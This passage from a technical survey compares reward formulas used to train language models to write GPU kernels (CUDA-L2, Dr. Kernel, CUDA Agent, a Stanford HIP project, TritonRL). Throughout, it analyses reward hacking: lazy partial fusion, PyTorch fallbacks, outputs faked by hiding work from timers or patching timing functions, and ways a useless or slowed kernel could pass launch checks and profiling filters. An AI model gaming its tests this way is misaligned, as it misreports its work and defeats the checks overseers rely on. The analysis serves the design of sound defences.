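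This is a legitimate optimization of the program the model was given, like a good compiler's removal of useless work. Returning zeros here is correct for both negative and positive inputs, whereas the ReLU shortcut that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-5.5's answers gave wrong results for negative inputs. The check on the lower limit also suggests that the model worked from the reference code, because a program based only on zeros in the test outputs wouldn't need it.

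It is still a poor task for training or measuring a kernel writer, because no engineer would want a network layer that always outputs zero. The model earned a reward of 120 for finding a mistake in the benchmark. A check that compares run times with the fastest the hardware allows would flag this program, since it finishes before any GPU could have done the convolution. But the convolution wasn't needed, so someone would still have to decide whether the skipped work mattered. Removing or repairing the task would be sensible and would lower the Level 2 average from 3.55 to 2.37.

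### CUDA-L2 adds penalties for error and length

Four of CUDA-L1's five authors worked on a successor for one operation, the multiplication of matrices of 16-bit numbers. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L2*, first trained a model on about 1,000 kernels of many types, with the speedup as the reward and the same smoothing and clipping. They then trained it only on matrix multiplication, with a new formula:

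$$r = \bar{s} - \alpha\,\bar{e} - \beta L$$

Here s̄ is the mean speedup over all test rounds, whereas CUDA-L1 took a median of averages. The term ē is the mean, over all rounds, of the largest difference in each round between an output element and its value in a more precise CPU calculation. L is the length of the code, and the positive weights α and β set the size of the two penalties.

The error penalty means a slower kernel can earn more than a faster one if it is more accurate. Suppose one kernel has a speedup of 1.10 and a largest error of 0.1, while another has a speedup of 1.15 and an error of 1.0. Ignoring code length, the more accurate kernel earns more if α is above about 0.056. If the reward instead used a pass-or-fail tolerance that both kernels met, the faster one would always earn more.

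The same α has a stronger effect on large matrices. Each output element is a sum of K products, so a larger K usually gives larger outputs. 16-bit numbers are spaced further apart at larger values, so even a perfect kernel has a larger rounding error. GRPO cancels the part of the error that all answers to a task share, but the differences in error between kernels also tend to grow.

The length penalty applies to the code, unlike the penalty on reasoning that ruined one of Kevin's early runs. Su and colleagues say it led the model to use CuTe, an NVIDIA library of building blocks for kernels, in complicated programs for large matrices. It could also favour falling back on NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication. Calling that takes very little code and runs at about the baseline's speed, so it would earn more than a long custom kernel of the same speed, unless a check rejected it.

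Su and colleagues also replaced the tolerance with an exact test. They fill both input matrices with zeros and ones, so every correct output is a whole number. A 16-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number below 2,048 exactly. The running total never decreases, so if the correct output is below 2,048, every partial sum is too. They therefore require an exact match for every output below 2,048 and don't check larger ones.

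The share of ones has to be chosen for the size of the matrix. If K is 16,384 and half the inputs are ones, the typical output is 4,096 and the test checks almost none of the output elements. With a quarter ones, the typical output is 1,024 and the test checks nearly all of them.

This makes it very hard for a stored result to pass, because the correct outputs change with each random input and even an error of 1 fails. But zeros and ones stay exact at almost any lower precision, so a kernel could convert its inputs to 8-bit integers, which an A100 can multiply up to twice as fast, and still pass. The error penalty discourages that if the team measures it on inputs with more varied values and sets α high enough.

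The new baselines are much harder to beat than the PyTorch programs in KernelBench. The strongest tries up to 100 algorithms from NVIDIA's cuBLASLt library and keeps the fastest. Across 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes on an A100, with kernels running back to back, CUDA-L2 was on average 11.4% faster than this baseline, with a median of 11.2%, and it was faster on 793 of the combinations. The mean and median are close, which indicates that the gain doesn't come from a few extreme results, whereas much of CUDA-L1's average did.

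Some of the improvement came from padding. For one size, the model padded a matrix from 8,192 rows to 8,320 so that it could divide the work into blocks of 160 rows. This increased the number of rows by 1.6%, but the kernel was 15.2% faster than the tuned library. With blocks of 128 rows, which needed no padding, it was only 0.4% faster.

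## Dr. Kernel: reward for the share of run time spent in the model's own kernels

Partial fusion appeared in the training of both Kevin and AutoTriton, and rewarding speed did not reliably remove it. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu et al., ICML 2026) made partial fusion its main target. It trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton kernels, and gave extra reward to programs that spend more of their run time in the model's own kernels.

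Dr. Kernel first fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on 8,000 examples in which a model improves a kernel over five turns. Reinforcement learning then ran for 300 steps, with 16 sequences per task and up to three turns in each.

### Correct code that saves almost no time

Liu and colleagues distinguish reward hacks from "lazy optimization", in which the model writes correct, working Triton code but replaces only a trivial operation. In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel took 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so even eliminating that time would have made the program only about 1.0001 times as fast.

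Amdahl's law, which *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) applies to generated kernels, gives the general limit. If an operation takes a share a of the run time and a new kernel makes it k times as fast, the share of the total run time saved is

$$a\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A kernel for a ReLU that takes 2% of the run time can therefore save at most 2%.

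Lazy programs can still do well on a benchmark that counts any speedup above 1. If a program's true speedup is 1.0001, timing noise determines whether it measures above 1, so it may count as faster than PyTorch about half the time. A threshold of 1.2 avoids this problem.

### The base reward and the launch check

The base reward for a program with speedup s is

$$R = C \cdot \big(1 + \min(s, 3)\big)$$

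C is 1 if the program is correct and passes a check for hacks, and 0 otherwise, so a detected hack earns 0, the same as a crash. A correct kernel earns 1.6 at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, 2.0 at the same speed, and at most 4.0.

The check is part of KernelGYM, the team's system for running generated code on many GPUs. KernelGYM runs each program and records the Triton kernels it launches. If the program launches none, C is 0. This catches programs that only call PyTorch. It also catches programs whose kernel is in a branch that never runs, which can fool checks that only read the code.

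A launch record shows that a kernel ran, but not that it did anything useful. A program can compute the answer in PyTorch and launch a kernel that copies it, or launch a kernel and ignore its output. The no-op test in *DRTriton* would catch the ignored kernel, but not a copy into a new buffer. Neither check detects lazy optimization, because the kernel in a lazy program does necessary work.

### Measuring the model's share of the run time

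To make the reward depend on how much work the model took over, Liu and colleagues used a profiler, a tool that records how long the GPU spends on each kernel. They add up the time spent in the model's kernels and divide it by the program's total GPU time:

$$PR = \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

They then add this profiling ratio to the reward:

$$R = C \cdot \big(1 + \min(s, 3) + PR\big)$$

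Suppose the reference spends 0.98 ms on a convolution and 0.02 ms on a ReLU. The model can write a kernel for the ReLU alone or one fused kernel for both operations.

| Program | Total time | Speedup | Profiling ratio | Base reward | With profiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch convolution, custom ReLU | 1.00 ms | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Fast fused kernel | 0.80 ms | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
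| Slow fused kernel | 1.67 ms | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.60 |

The profiling term widens the reward gap between the fast fused kernel and the custom ReLU from 0.25 to 1.23, so the fast fused kernel is worth attempting at a greater risk of failure. If the model gets the ReLU right 80% of the time, the fast fused kernel has to work 71% of the time to earn the same average reward under the base formula, but only 50% of the time with the profiling term.

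That is still a high success rate for a fused convolution, which the team's models struggled to write well. In Liu and colleagues' example of better fusion, custom kernels took 86% of the GPU time, but the program used PyTorch for a convolution.

### Dropping answers with a low share

Lazy answers are easy to write, so they can still make up much of the training data even if each one earns less. Liu and colleagues therefore also drop many of them before the update. They keep each answer with probability

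$$p = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{PR - 0.3}{0.1},\ 0\right),\ 1\right)$$

Dr. Kernel drops every answer with a profiling ratio of 0.3 or less, keeps an answer at 0.35 with 50% probability, and keeps every answer at 0.4 or more. The paper calls this profiling-based rejection sampling.

In the example, the custom ReLU has a ratio of 0.02, so the model never trains on it. Lowering the reward might not be enough on its own, because a reward of 2.02 could still be well above average in a group with many failures, and training would then make that answer more likely.

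### Leaving an answer out of its own average

Liu and colleagues also changed how training compares the answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and that average includes the answer itself. A good answer therefore raises the average that it has to beat. Subtracting an average leaves the expected update unchanged if the average doesn't depend on the answer in question. The other answers' rewards meet this condition, because the model samples them independently. The answer's own reward doesn't, and it makes up 1/N of the average in a group of N, so including it shrinks the expected update by a factor of 1 − 1/N. The repair is to compare each answer with the average of the others:

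$$A_i = G_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} G_j$$

Here G is the sum of the rewards for the current turn and all later ones. If one answer in a group of 16 earns 2.60 and the other 15 earn nothing, the successful answer's advantage rises from 2.44 to 2.60, and each failure's advantage falls from −0.16 to −0.17.

Every advantage in the group grows by a factor of 16/15. With a fixed group size, the repair is therefore equivalent to GRPO without standard-deviation division and with a 6.7% higher learning rate. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives the same factor and notes that the learning rate can absorb it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the factor normally doesn't matter, and *What Broke & Why* says the practical difference should be modest.

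Liu and colleagues' GRPO run nevertheless stopped improving after roughly 200 steps, while their leave-one-out run did better at every turn. They point out that leave-one-out keeps the updates on the right scale when group sizes vary. In a group of two, for example, including an answer in its own average halves the expected update. If their GRPO run also divided by the standard deviation, as the original algorithm does, that could be another cause of the difference.

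The leave-one-out formula doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 2.02 if it is the custom ReLU and 3.25 if it is the fast fused kernel. With the division, either would get 3.87.

Liu and colleagues also compare each answer only with the average for answers from the same turn, which removes the bias towards early turns in Kevin's training. This matters more here because they don't discount later rewards, so early turns collect even larger totals.

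### What the ablations found

Liu and colleagues report most of their ablations as training curves.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No hack check | Training stops improving after about 50 steps |
| GRPO instead of leave-one-out | Training stops improving after about 200 steps |
| No credit for later turns | Much weaker first attempts |
| Filter for unstable updates, without profiling | Steadier training, but no higher ceiling on the share at least 1.2 times as fast |
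| The same filter, plus the profiling reward and rejection sampling | A substantially larger share at least 1.2 times as fast |
| A hard cutoff at a ratio of 0.3 | Worse than the gradual filter, but better and steadier than no profiling |

The team's first explanation for lazy optimization was unstable updates, which they tested by filtering answers. One program generates the answers during training and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The team kept an answer only if the average per-token ratio between the two probabilities was within 0.1% of 1. This limit still allows large differences in long answers. Over 5,000 tokens, an average ratio of 1.001 makes the whole answer about 148 times as likely in one program as in the other. The team also rejected any answer in which a single token's ratio fell below 0.0001.

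Training became steadier, but the share of answers at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch didn't reach a higher level. This is good evidence that instability wasn't the main cause of lazy optimization. The evidence for the profiling terms is less precise, since the written results don't give final scores with and without each term. Because the metric counts only correct answers that meet the speed threshold, a rise could come from better correctness or from more ambitious kernels.

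On Level 2, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate of detected hacks fell from about 20% at the start of training to around 3%. On Level 1, the rate was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. These rates come from the same kind of check that the model trained against, so they would miss kernels that run without doing useful work.

### The gap at 1.2 remains

The table shows the percentage of Level 2 answers that passed each speed threshold. The last column shows the share of the faster answers that were at least 1.2 times as fast. A low share is a sign of lazy optimization.

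| Model | Faster than PyTorch | At least 1.2 times as fast | Share of faster answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.6 | 64% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 43% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 52% |
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 26.7 | 53% |

Dr. Kernel does much better than AutoTriton, but reinforcement learning added more small speedups than large ones. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 37.2 percentage points at the lower speedup threshold and 14.4 at the higher one.

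A later paper, *daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), retrained both Dr. Kernel models as baselines for its own system and found a larger gap between the two thresholds. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.8% for any speedup and 9.4% for a speedup of at least 1.2 times, and the larger model scored 58.5% and 18.1%. Only 31% of the larger model's faster answers were at least 1.2 times as fast, about the same share as for AutoTriton. The larger model's score at that threshold rose early in training, then levelled off and gradually declined.

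Fu and colleagues had a reason to want their own system to compare well, but it uses the same profiling reward and shows the same pattern. Of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers, 70.6% are faster than PyTorch and 27.1% are at least 1.2 times as fast. The profiling terms may reduce lazy optimization, but they don't eliminate it.

Many of the remaining speedups also disappear against a stronger baseline. When Liu and colleagues measured speed against `torch.compile`, the share of Dr. Kernel-14B's Level 2 answers that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline fell from 25.6% to 1.9%, and GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. PyTorch's compiler already fuses simple operations, so a model that does only that gains little.

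*FastKernels* (2026) tested Dr. Kernel against kernels experts wrote for production software. In a test that combined only the model's successful kernels, the speedup fell from 1.29 at the simplest of three levels to 1.07 and then 1.03 at the more complex ones, where fusion should offer the largest gains.

Liu and colleagues improved the 14-billion-parameter model's results on KernelBench by letting it continue past three turns while showing it only its four best earlier attempts. The share of Level 2 answers with a speedup of at least 1.2x rose to 31.6% on the last turn, and to 47.8% when they picked the best kernel from each sequence of turns.

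### Can a slow kernel earn more?

A model could raise its profiling ratio by making its own kernel slower. Liu and colleagues argue that the speed term prevents this, because the ratio adds at most 1 to the reward. Their argument holds by a small margin for a single kernel below the speed cap.

Let the reference take 1 ms, and let c be the time the new program spends in PyTorch and x the time it spends in custom kernels. For speedups up to 3, the reward for a correct program is

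$$R = 1 + \frac{1}{c+x} + \frac{x}{c+x} = 1 + \frac{1+x}{c+x}$$

If c is below 1, this falls as x grows, so slowing the kernel down always costs something. But when c is close to 1, it costs almost nothing. Here is the custom ReLU from the earlier example, with the convolution still taking 0.98 ms:

| Time in custom ReLU | Speedup | Profiling ratio | Reward | Chance of staying in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
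| 0.02 ms | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2.020 | 0% |
| 0.53 ms | 0.66 | 0.35 | 2.013 | 51% |
| 0.66 ms | 0.61 | 0.40 | 2.012 | 100% |

Making the ReLU 33 times slower lowers the reward by 0.008 points and guarantees that the answer stays in the training data. If the slow version's reward is above the average it is compared with, training makes that version more likely, while the fast version cannot be reinforced. Liu and colleagues don't report any kernels like this. The rise in answers at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch also suggests that the trick didn't become common, since a program that uses it runs slower than PyTorch.

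The speed term offers less protection when the model replaces more of the program with slow code. A fully custom program earns 2 + s, so it beats the custom ReLU's 2.02 at any speedup above 0.02. A fused kernel that takes 40 times as long as PyTorch would earn slightly more than the ReLU program, which matches PyTorch's speed. This could help a model that is still learning to write convolutions, but it is a bad incentive if the model keeps writing slow ones.

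The same property gives a genuine kernel a higher reward than a PyTorch fallback. Suppose a program does all the work in PyTorch in 1 ms and also launches a useless kernel. With c = 1, its reward is 2.00 however long the useless kernel runs. A fully custom kernel at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed gets 2.60. Under Kevin's formula, the PyTorch program would have received a higher reward than the custom kernel. But the useless kernel still passes the launch check, and if it runs for at least 0.67 ms, the program also passes rejection sampling.

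Rejection sampling can also discard good kernels, because a custom kernel's share of the run time shrinks as it gets faster. Suppose the reference spends 0.5 ms on a convolution and 0.5 ms on the operations after it. A custom kernel that does those later operations in 0.1 ms gives a speedup of 1.67, but its profiling ratio is 0.17, so the filter always drops it. A slower kernel that takes 0.4 ms gives a speedup of 1.11 and a ratio of 0.44, so the filter always keeps it. The faster kernel earns the higher reward, 2.83 versus 2.56, but the model can learn only from the slower one.

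Amdahl's law suggests a better measure, the share of the reference's run time spent on the operations that the custom kernels replace. It would be 50% for both of these kernels and 2% for the ReLU, no matter how slowly the custom ReLU kernel ran. But the profiler would have to match each custom kernel to the operations it replaced, which is hard when a program fuses or reorders them.

Above the speed cap, slowing the custom kernel does raise the reward. A program that spends 0.1 ms in PyTorch and 0.1 ms in a custom kernel has a speedup of 5 and a reward of 4.50. If the custom kernel took 0.23 ms, the speedup would still be just above the cap of 3, and the reward would rise to about 4.70. This should rarely matter on Level 2, where only about 2% of Dr. Kernel-14B's answers were at least twice as fast as PyTorch.

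### Paying for coverage or requiring it

Liu and colleagues fairly criticise AutoTriton for leaving speed out of its reward, but their experiments show that rewarding speed wasn't enough to prevent lazy optimization.

*Dr. Kernel* also criticises *TritonRL* for using a language model to judge whether a kernel is genuine, calling this imprecise. The judge's published error rates are a reasonable defence. Its false positive and false negative rates were both 2% against a stronger model's labels on 4,000 kernels, though they were 5% and 9% respectively against human labels on 22. The launch check doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but it is narrower. A launch record can't distinguish useful kernels from those that only copy data, which TritonRL's judge looks for.

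The projects also disagree about what counts as cheating. TritonRL instructs its judge to reject any program that leaves core computation to PyTorch, and *MusaCoder* treats forbidden PyTorch fallbacks as failures. Strict rules like these don't measure the share of run time, so a slow custom kernel can't inflate it. But they can also reject useful programs. Liu and colleagues' example of better fusion would fail TritonRL's rule because it still uses PyTorch for one convolution, even though custom kernels account for 86% of its GPU time.

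## CUDA Agent and Stanford's AMD project: fixed steps and a ceiling in place of an open-ended speedup

Dr. Kernel's formula caps the speedup at 3. Two other projects from 2026 also limit the reward for speed. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the speedup with a few fixed rewards, and a Stanford group working on AMD's chips capped the speedup at 3.

### CUDA Agent's four possible rewards

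Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters. It works as an agent, editing files, compiling code and running test and timing scripts for up to 150 turns. The finished program then earns one of four rewards. They depend on its run time t and on two baselines, PyTorch's default mode, called eager, and `torch.compile`:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program is incorrect} \\ 1 & \text{if it is correct but not clearly faster than eager PyTorch} \\ 2 & \text{if it is clearly faster than eager PyTorch only} \\ 3 & \text{if it is clearly faster than both baselines} \end{cases}$$

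"Clearly faster" means that the program takes over 5% less time than the baseline, a speedup of more than about 1.053. Here is what that pays when eager PyTorch takes 1.5 ms and the compiled version takes 1 ms, next to a raw speedup over the compiler:

| Program's time | Stepped reward | Raw speedup over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 ms | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.40 ms | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.96 ms | 2 | 1.04 |
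| 0.94 ms | 3 | 1.06 |
| 0.10 ms | 3 | 10.00 |

Cutting the time from 1.40 to 0.96 ms doesn't change the reward, but cutting another 0.02 ms raises it by a full point. On tasks where the compiler is slower than eager mode, the middle step disappears, because any program that clearly beats eager PyTorch also clearly beats the compiler.

The fixed steps remove one of the incentives behind Kevin's copying. A program that only calls PyTorch earns a reward of 1, no more than a genuine kernel that runs at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed. But copying is still more reliable than writing a kernel, and a program that passed the reference through `torch.compile` could earn 2, so a ban on fallbacks is still necessary.

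It also gives no extra reward for lazy optimization that saves less than 5% of the run time.

### Outliers and easy tasks

Dai and colleagues say they did not use the raw speedup because outliers distort it and it favours tasks that are easy to speed up. In their own results, the model's kernel for the diagonal-matrix task from the first section was 73 times as fast as the compiled reference, and its program for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, was 3.59 times as fast. Compared with matching the compiler's speed, these results would add 72.3 and 2.6 to a raw reward, so the easier trick would count 28 times as much, whereas both programs earn 3 under the fixed steps.

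How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. GRPO already removes differences in scale between tasks by dividing by the group's standard deviation. CUDA Agent uses PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic. PPO doesn't rescale rewards task by task, so a few tasks with huge speedups can dominate an update. The critic would also have to predict rewards ranging from −1 to more than 70.

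### The comparison with a raw speedup

To test the fixed steps, Dai and colleagues trained another version whose reward was the speedup over `torch.compile` for a correct program and −1 for an incorrect one. The table gives results on all 250 KernelBench tasks, using the best program from each run. The average speedups are geometric means over correct programs, so a single extreme result has little effect.

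| Model | Correct | Faster than eager | Faster than compiled | Speedup over eager | Speedup over compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Trained on raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Trained on steps | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, untrained on this task | 95.2% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 1.99 | 1.46 |

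The two rewards produced similar correctness but very different speeds. Some of the gain over the compiler is unsurprising, since the top step rewards beating the compiler. The rise in average speedup from 1.25 to 2.11 is more impressive, because the steps give no extra reward for improvements beyond 5%.

The model may have exceeded the 5% threshold for two reasons. It was instructed to treat 5% as a minimum and keep optimizing. Fusing several operations also often saves far more than 5% at once, so a program that passes the last step may do so by a wide margin.

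This is good evidence against an unlimited speedup reward with PPO, but it doesn't show that steps are better than a cap. Unlike the stepped reward, the raw version has no upper limit, rewards every small improvement, and ignores the eager baseline. A raw version capped at 3 would have separated the effect of having no limit from the effect of rewarding small improvements. *AMDKernelVault*, which reused most of CUDA Agent's 6,000 training tasks, found that the exact cap on its smooth speed term mattered little, though the cap did steady late training against noisy speedups above 15. Its much smaller model usually stayed well below the cap.

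Other choices mattered besides the reward. The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues then added a stage of supervised training on the model's own successful runs and trained the critic in advance. Training collapsed again when they left out either addition, and the last version before the collapse beat the compiler on only about 50% of tasks, which is worse than the version trained on raw speedups.

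By level, the final model beat the compiler on 97%, 100% and 90% of tasks, although the paper's abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92%. If the model did as well on its training tasks, nearly every program would earn a reward of 3 by the end of training, and the model could learn little more about speed from the reward. Adding a further step, for instance at twice the compiler's speed, would again give faster programs a higher reward.

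### Two kernels near a threshold

Timing noise affects a stepped reward only near a threshold, where a small measurement error can move a kernel to a different step. Suppose the compiled reference takes exactly 1 ms, eager PyTorch is much slower, and measurements of the generated kernel vary with a standard deviation of 1%. The kernel reaches the top step if its measured time is below 0.95 ms.

| True time | Chance of earning 3 | Average stepped reward | Average raw speedup |
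|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 ms | Almost 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.955 ms | 30% | 2.30 | 1.05 |
| 0.945 ms | 70% | 2.70 | 1.06 |
| 0.800 ms | Almost 100% | 3.00 | 1.25 |

The middle two kernels differ by about 1% in speed. On average, the faster one gets 0.40 more reward with the fixed steps and 0.01 more with the raw speedup. But in 9% of comparisons with the fixed steps, the slower kernel gets a reward of 3 and the faster one gets 2.

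The 5% margin does keep programs that only match the compiler from reaching the top step by luck.

A threshold also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a model has a program worth 2 and considers a rewrite that will either earn 3 or break the code. If it had to commit to the rewrite before testing it, the rewrite would need more than a 75% chance of success to be worth trying. CUDA Agent can test the rewrite and go back to the old version, so a failed attempt only uses up some of its turns. Once its program earns 3, further rewrites can't increase the reward.

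### Locked scripts and a ban that works while the code runs

An agent with a command line has more ways to cheat than a model that only submits code. It could edit the test, for example. Dai and colleagues describe five protections:

- File permissions stop the agent from changing the test and timing scripts.
- Calls to `torch.nn.functional` fail while the generated program runs.
- The program must match the reference on five random inputs, as in KernelBench.
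- The timing script warms up, waits for the GPU to finish, and averages repeated measurements.
- The agent has no web access.

CUDA Agent also drops training tasks with constant or nearly identical outputs, like the one on which CUDA-L1 scored a 120x speedup by returning zeros. It keeps only tasks whose reference code takes between 1 and 100 ms in eager mode, long enough that kernel start-up time matters little.

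The ban on PyTorch functions works much like the one a KernelBench reviewer suggested in place of Kevin's word search. It is narrower than the written rules, which forbid all PyTorch operations in the model's Python file except creating tensors. The ResNet program in the paper breaks those rules by calling `torch.rsqrt` and multiplying tensors in Python. These operations are small and harmless, but `torch.matmul` is also outside `torch.nn.functional`, and a program could use it for the main computation.

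For the hardest operations, the rules allow the agent to use NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication and require it to use NVIDIA's cuDNN library for convolutions. They therefore require what other projects treat as partial fusion, and the top reward step depends only on whether the whole program is faster than the compiler's version.

Locking the timing script doesn't protect it if it runs the generated program in the same Python process, because the program can replace the timing functions in memory without touching the file. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, found altered timing functions in 3.3% of agents' submissions, hidden GPU streams in 2.5% and stored outputs in 1.6%. It rejected 14.5% of submissions in all.

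The most common exploit there, at 6.4%, was computing at lower precision than the task specified. CUDA Agent's instructions recommend lower precision "where appropriate", with a tolerance of 0.01, so the two projects disagree about whether this is cheating. Lower precision could make the top step easy to reach. Zhang and colleagues estimate that turning on TF32 makes PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of KernelBench tasks. If the baselines leave TF32 off, a program can clear both 5% thresholds on many of those tasks by calling cuBLAS with it enabled.

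The ResNet program also turns TF32 on when it starts and off when it finishes. PyTorch allows TF32 for convolutions by default, so if the script then timed the reference in the same process, the reference would run more slowly than usual. Resetting PyTorch's options before each measurement, or timing the programs in separate processes, would prevent this.

Dai and colleagues don't report how often the model tried to cheat or how many attempts the protections caught, so their description is more useful as a list of defences than as evidence that those defences were sufficient.

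### Stanford's ceiling of 3

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller project. HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has far less public code to learn from. The lab created 500 PyTorch tasks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write working HIP kernels for them. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on this data, then trained the model with a version of GRPO, using four answers per task.

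A kernel earns a positive reward only if it compiles and produces the right output. The reward then grows with the kernel's speedup over PyTorch, up to 3. The lab took this structure from Dr. Kernel, along with the practice of leaving each answer's reward out of the average it is compared with. It also made three changes.

When a kernel fails, the model sees the code and the error and gets up to three more attempts. Unlike Kevin, it gets no further turn after a correct kernel, so the extra attempts train it to repair broken kernels but not to speed up working ones.

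Second, like CUDA-L1's team, the lab clips rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from a recent mean, here that of the last 100 rewards. When few kernels work, however, a correct kernel is itself an outlier. Suppose a share p of the recent rewards equal 1, for kernels that match PyTorch's speed, and the rest are 0. The upper limit is then

$$L = p + 1.5\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With 13% of kernels correct, the limit is 0.63. A kernel that matches PyTorch's speed and one that is three times as fast both get 0.63, so the extra speed adds no reward. This happens whenever fewer than about 31% of kernels are correct. With 60% correct, the limit is 1.33, far below the official ceiling of 3.

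Third, before training, another model read the logs of failed attempts and extracted lessons, which the lab put in the training prompts.

The lab also ran correct, broken and deliberately deceptive programs through both the correctness test and the language model that screened kernels, and recorded the mistakes each made. This tested both checks directly, without waiting for training to expose their flaws.

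### Better correctness, but little speed

On Level 2, correctness rose from 13% after fine-tuning to 60% after reinforcement learning. Speed hardly improved, and no kernel gained much. The lab says roughly 60% of correct Level 2 kernels matched PyTorch's speed and over half reached at least half its speed. Any kernel that matches PyTorch's speed also reaches half of it, so the 60% may instead be the share of kernels that were correct, regardless of speed.

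The lab reports no outright hacks, but the model learned to fuse only some of a task's operations. In one task, a transposed convolution is followed by a bias, two limits on the output range, a multiplication and a division. The fine-tuned model left the convolution to PyTorch and fused the rest, and reinforcement learning strengthened this pattern.

The lab describes this as better judgement about what to optimize, while Liu and colleagues would call it lazy optimization, and both descriptions fit. The more ambitious programs often failed. One defined separate kernels for a convolution, a normalization, a pooling step and an activation, but ended before combining them. Another ran the convolution in PyTorch and then a second convolution in its own kernel. Leaving the convolution alone was the safer way to earn reward, as with AutoTriton, but it left most of the run time untouched.

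On whole networks, the model often created new random weights instead of keeping the reference's, so its output could never match the reference output. A speed reward can't fix this, because the speed term applies only to programs whose output matches.

The ceiling of 3 can't matter much when almost no kernel comes near it, so we can't learn much about its effect from these results. The clipping rule and the lack of further attempts after a success are more likely to have held back speed, although the lab didn't test either separately.

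### A faked speedup of 18 and an honest one of 10

Suppose one program does its work where the timer doesn't measure it and shows a speedup of 18, as CUDA-L1's early programs did on average, while another really is ten times as fast as both baselines. A raw speedup reward gives the first program 18 and the second 10. With a ceiling of 3, or with CUDA Agent's steps, each program gets 3. Both designs reduce the first program's reward by more, but neither ranks the second program above it.

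The main benefit is that an imperfect cheating detector becomes more useful. For an honest kernel with a speedup of 2 over both baselines, the table shows the share of fakes a detector must catch before the honest kernel's reward matches the average reward for a fake. A detected fake is treated as incorrect.

| Reward | Honest kernel always works | Honest kernel works half the time |
|---|---|---|
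| Raw speedup | 89% | 94% |
| Speedup capped at 3 | 33% | 67% |
| CUDA Agent's steps | 0% | 50% |

With fixed reward steps, a reliable honest kernel already earns as much as an undetected fake. This advantage shrinks on hard tasks, where the best honest program may be correct but slow. Such a program earns 1, so the detector must again catch half the fakes to keep faking from earning more on average.

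Limiting the reward can also make cheating harder to notice. When the reward is the raw speedup, the model earns more by faking a larger one, and a sudden 18x speedup is likely to be inspected. With CUDA Agent's fixed steps, a program can get the full reward by hiding 6% of its run time, which DeepReinforce's method of checking programs after a large jump would miss.

Capping the reward means that a legitimate program earns nothing extra for an exceptional speedup. One of CUDA Agent's tasks multiplies a batch of inputs by a large weight matrix and then adds up each row of the result. The model wrote a program that adds up the weights first, which cut the work from about 137 billion arithmetic operations to 84 million and made the program 24 times as fast as the compiler's version. A program only 6% faster than the compiler's version would have earned the same 3 points.

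The model found the shortcut anyway, perhaps because NVIDIA's matrix multiplication is so well tuned that avoiding it was easier than beating it by 5%. When a modest fusion clears the last threshold, the fixed steps don't reward finding a better algorithm. Stanford's ceiling would still reward raising the speedup from 1.06 to 3, but nothing beyond that. A higher ceiling rewards more real improvement, but it also rewards fakes more. Under the logarithmic reward in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, capped at a speedup of 16, the real speedup of 10 would score 3.3 and the faked 18 would score 4.0.

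## The same kernels scored under each formula

The projects used different models, tasks and hardware, so their results can't show how the formulas alone would rank the same programs. A calculation can. Suppose the task is a convolution followed by a ReLU, and a model submits seven programs:

- code that compiles but computes the wrong result
- a copy of the reference, with a speedup of 1.0
- a custom ReLU beside PyTorch's convolution, with a speedup of 1.02
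- an honest kernel with a speedup of 0.6
- an honest kernel with a speedup of 1.3
- an honest kernel with a speedup of 10
- a program that hides its work from the timer and shows a speedup of 18

The honest kernels and the last program do both operations in custom code. All speedups are relative to PyTorch's default mode. On this task, `torch.compile` runs the reference 1.5 times as fast as that mode, which affects only CUDA Agent's steps.

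### TritonRL's two rewards

Kevin, AutoTriton, CUDA-L1, Dr. Kernel and CUDA Agent give each program a single reward. *TritonRL* gives two. Its model first writes a plan and then the code, and each part has its own reward:

$$R_{\text{plan}} = v \cdot c \cdot \min(s, 2), \qquad R_{\text{code}} = v \cdot c$$

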